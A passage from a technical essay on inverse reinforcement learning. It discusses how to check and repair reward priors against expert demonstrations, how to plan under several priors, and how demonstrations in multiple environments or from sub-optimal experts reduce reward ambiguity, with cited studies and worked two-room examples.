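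No published study in inverse reinforcement learning seems to have checked a reward prior against real experts. Many studies use a uniform prior by default. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does so, but notes that other priors could add knowledge of the task. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) switched after early experiments from a uniform prior to one that favours zero rewards and simple reward rules. Xu and Rivera carried out most of the steps of such a check when they measured how policies for random rewards behave, but they compared these policies with random policies instead of real experts.

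### Two priors that pass the same check

A check in one environment can test only the distribution over policies that the prior induces, not how the prior spreads weight over rewards that explain the same policy. For example, one of the equal-weight priors described earlier centres every policy's values on zero, and another centres them higher where the policy settles. Both would get the same result on any such check, but they lead to opposite behaviour when someone crosses the wires in room 1.

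To tell such priors apart, we need to watch the same experts in a second environment. In step 3 we would then solve for each simulated expert's policy in both environments and compare the pairs. Suppose some experts went to room 2 and stayed there in the original rooms, where "leave" works in both directions. We cross the wires in room 1 and start them there again. The two priors give these probabilities:

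| What the expert does in the rewired rooms | Flat prior, γ close to 1 | Equal-weight prior, γ = 0.9 and C₁ = C₂ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Settles in room 2 | 82% | 16% |
| Remains in room 1 | 15% | 51% |
| Goes back and forth | 3% | 33% |

Ten experts would usually be enough to tell these priors apart. For example, the probability that at least eight of the ten settle in room 2 is 75% under the flat prior and about 1 in 80,000 under the equal-weight prior. The probabilities under the equal-weight prior depend on the constants C₁ and C₂, so a real test would have to fix them in advance.

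### Repairing a prior that fails

The simplest correction is to reweight each reward according to the policy it leads to. In the example with 20 experts, 10% stayed, but the flat prior gives staying a probability of 1%. We multiply the density of every reward that makes the robot stay by 10, and the density of all other rewards by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. The version of Lazzati and Metelli's prior that uses chosen policy weights allows the same correction.

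With only twenty experts, however, a 95% confidence interval for the share who stay runs from 1% to 32%, so the right factor could be anything from about 1 to 32. In larger environments we can't estimate a separate weight for every policy, so we would have to group policies by features such as how far they travel before stopping.

Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) automate this step in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*. Their method, Experts-as-Priors, learns from the demonstrations of many experts who each knew something about their own task that the demonstrations don't record. For example, a teacher may know how each student learns best. The method looks for the prior over tasks that makes the demonstrations most probable. If the general form of the prior is known, the method fits its parameters. Otherwise, it takes the priors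 that explain the demonstrations well enough and chooses the one closest to a reference, such as the uniform prior.

They tested it on a choice between ten slot machines, with 1,000 expert choices as data and 1,500 rounds for the learner to play. The table gives the total reward lost compared with always playing the best machine.

| Learner's prior | Best machine varies little between tasks | Varies moderately | Varies a lot |
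|---|---|---|---|
| True prior | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| Fitted, correct form | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
| Closest to the reference | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Fitted, wrong form (normal distribution) | 546.5 | 492.5 | 461.8 |

The fitted prior did about as well as the true one when its form was correct, but very badly when it was a normal distribution. The losses in the third row are partly due to that version's approximate sampling. With the same kind of sampling, the true prior lost 11.0, 21.2 and 39.9.

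In a second test, the learner had to find a hidden goal on a 30-by-30 grid. The learned prior helped most when the goal was always in the same place, and its advantage over a method that ignored the experts shrank as the possible locations spread out. All the experts were simulated, and Balazadeh and colleagues list the lack of experiments with people as a limitation. Their learner also receives rewards in its own task, so it can recover from a poor prior, unlike a learner that has only demonstrations.

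Their method does not remove the ambiguity about rewards, and they point out that infinitely many priors can explain the demonstrations equally well. The version that stays close to a reference prior w₀ multiplies w₀ by a factor that depends only on how probable each reward makes the demonstrations. If the transitions are known and fixed, that probability depends on the reward only through the expert's policy, so the learned prior is c(π_r)w₀(r), the same kind of reweighting as before. The factor c(π_r) cancels once the learner knows the new expert's policy, so this version keeps the shape of the reference prior within each policy's feasible set, however many experts we record in one environment.

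Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a hierarchical alternative in the same work as their policies-first prior. The learner assumes that each demonstrator's reward comes from an unknown distribution, places a prior on that distribution, and updates its beliefs about both the rewards and the distribution. This tracks how uncertain the fitted prior is, which matters with only 20 experts. They simulated 20 random tasks, with noisy demonstrations of 50 steps each. The hierarchical method lost less value than a method that treated each task separately, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. A version that assumed one shared reward for all the tasks slowly got worse. The test favoured the hierarchical method because the simulated rewards came from the type of distribution it assumes.

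A third option is to collect cases where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with rewards, and the behaviour need not be close to optimal. The rewards in the training set act as the prior. Unlike demonstrations alone, these rewards contain information about V, but only if someone can state them correctly.

People may also revise a prior by hand. *PriorWeaver* (2025) describes software in which analysts build the dataset they expect to see, derive a prior from it, and compare the prior's simulated predictions with their expectations. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a similar process, repeated until the prior agrees closely with expert knowledge. A driving instructor could check a prior over drivers' rewards this way by looking at simulated routes, which is much easier than judging the numerical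 rewards assigned to actions. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that because we can test priors this way, we don't need to find a unique, objectively correct one, a search with "an uninspiring track record".

### Planning with several priors

More than one prior will often pass these checks. A learner can then compute the mean reward under each prior, plan with each mean reward, and see whether the choice of prior affects what it should do.

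Take the one-way rooms with two buttons each, and an expert who starts in room 2 and always presses "stay". The robot must act in the same rooms but starts in room 1. Earlier sections worked out what four priors recommend:

| Prior | The robot should leave room 1 if γ′ is above |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0 |
| Flat, reweighted so that every policy has weight 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Lazzati and Metelli's equal-weight prior | 0 |
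| Equal-weight prior with rescaled advantages | 0.68 |

At γ′ = 0.9, leaving is the best action under all four priors. It is also best under any mixture of the four, because the mixture's mean reward is a weighted average of theirs. This isn't guaranteed for other priors, so the list should include priors with different shapes.

In the two-way rooms with the wires crossed in room 1, the flat-prior learner moves to room 2 and the equal-weight learner stays in room 1. We could use a worst-case rule and choose the behaviour whose largest average loss under any of the priors is smallest. From the scores given earlier, staying loses 5.7 under the flat prior and moving loses 10 under the equal-weight prior, so the robot should stay. But doubling the width of the flat prior's box doubles the first loss to 11.4, and the robot should then move. We can't infer that scale from the demonstrations, so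 we can't apply the rule without another assumption. It would be better to ask the expert or watch it in the rewired rooms.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) reports the closest thing to a published sensitivity test. In its experiment, the expert knows which room holds a treasure and goes straight there, while the learner doesn't know and can listen for clues first. The expert never needs to listen, so its demonstrations don't show how much listening is worthwhile. The paper tests uniform priors over different intervals between −100 and 10, and reports how long the learner listened and how often it found the treasure. For each prior, the method learned the best policy under that prior. This confirms that the method works as intended, but doesn't show which prior to use.

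### Watching experts in more than one environment

A learner can also collect evidence that makes the inferred reward depend less on the prior. For soft-optimal experts, the most effective evidence is demonstrations of the same reward in environments with different transition dynamics.

The two rooms show why. Suppose two rewards both fit a soft-optimal expert in the original rooms and in the rewired ones. Their difference must then be a shaping term in both environments, V(s) − γΣp(s′|s,a)V(s′) in the first and the same expression with some W and the new transitions in the second. The buttons in room 2 work as before, so comparing them gives V = W. Comparing "stay" in room 1 gives

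V(1) − γV(1) = V(1) − γV(2),

so V(1) = V(2). The two rewards can differ only by a constant, which has no effect on behaviour anywhere. One crossed wire has removed all the ambiguity that mattered.

The general condition, as *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives it, is

rank[ E − γP₀, E − γP₁ ] = 2|S| − 1,

where E − γP is the matrix that turns V into a shaping term, and P₀ and P₁ hold the transitions of the two environments. The theorem also needs exact knowledge of both policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that finding the reward up to a constant is necessary for transfer to arbitrary new transitions and safety constraints. They also showed that even the usual result for one environment depends on the entropy bonus,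 and can fail with other bonuses or when the expert has to obey safety constraints. For an optimal expert, the scale of the rewards remains unknown in any number of environments.

With finite data, the rank condition is not enough. In one counterexample, the expert is rewarded for being in a particular state, but its actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds, yet the opposite of the true reward explains both sets of demonstrations almost perfectly, and optimizing that reward gives bad results in an environment where actions matter. The 2024 work therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the two environments' transitions differ. If they differ enough, demonstrations from two experts are sufficient for the learned reward to transfer approximately to any transitions, while demonstrations from one expert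 are sufficient only when the transitions change slightly.

Villin and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where to watch the expert. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They assume a soft-optimal expert with a known λ and a reward that is a bounded linear function of known features. If the first phase takes up at most half the budget and the learner doesn't request too many demonstrations at a time, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as one over the number of demonstrations.

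For an environment outside the available set, the proven bound has a second term, which comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but not in any available environment. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, so a prior still has to supply those parts of the reward.

In tests on 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as simple cycling did after 100. This version often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If the expert then wanders at random, its behavior shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

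Rewards learned from a varied set of ten environments were also tested on 1,000 unseen ones. The worst loss was 0.126 for the version without the first phase and 0.196 for cycling. Rewards learned in a single environment had a loss of 0.244, higher than the 0.200 from copying the expert's actions.

### Imperfect experts and simpler rewards

Less skilled experts can help if we know roughly how far they fall short of optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, considered a learner that watches one optimal expert and several others whose expected return from every state is within a known amount ξ of the optimal expert's. They proved that the expected discounted total of the absolute advantage |A(s,a)| along each additional expert's path can be at most ξ.

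In the original two rooms, suppose an amateur always presses "stay" in room 1, where the optimal expert leaves. With γ = 0.9, the amateur loses |A|/(1 − γ) = 10|A|, where A is the advantage of "stay". If we know this loss is at most 9, A must be between −0.9 and 0. The optimal expert's demonstrations alone show only that A isn't positive.

An amateur who behaves exactly like the expert adds no constraint on the reward, and neither does a very loose limit on the loss. The theorem also does not constrain V any further. The destination reward and the habit reward have the same advantage values, so data from amateurs in the original rooms could not distinguish them, however many amateurs there were.

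Kim and colleagues show that the learner may not need an optimal expert. If imperfect demonstrators cover enough of the environment, and their declared limits are valid and tight enough, the rewards that fit all of them come close to the feasible set of an optimal expert. In a test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while a maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55.

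They also trained a small language model on demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64% with one. Neither experiment tests a reward prior, because they choose among the feasible rewards by maximising the gap between the demonstrators and a weak baseline.

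A learner can also restrict the form of the reward. If rewards depend only on the room, both buttons in a room must have the same reward. For a soft-optimal expert in the original rooms, this gives two equations:

γ( V(2) − V(1) ) = λ log( π(leave|1) / π(stay|1) )

γ( V(2) − V(1) ) = λ log( π(stay|2) / π(leave|2) ).

Either equation determines V up to a constant. Using both also tests the assumption, because the odds of choosing the button that leads to room 2 must be the same in both rooms. A soft-optimal expert who pressed "leave" in room 1 with probability 0.71 and "stay" in room 2 with probability 0.87 would fail this test, since the odds are 2.4 and 6.7. But an expert with equally strong habits in the two rooms would pass, and the learner would wrongly conclude that this expert wants to be in room 2.
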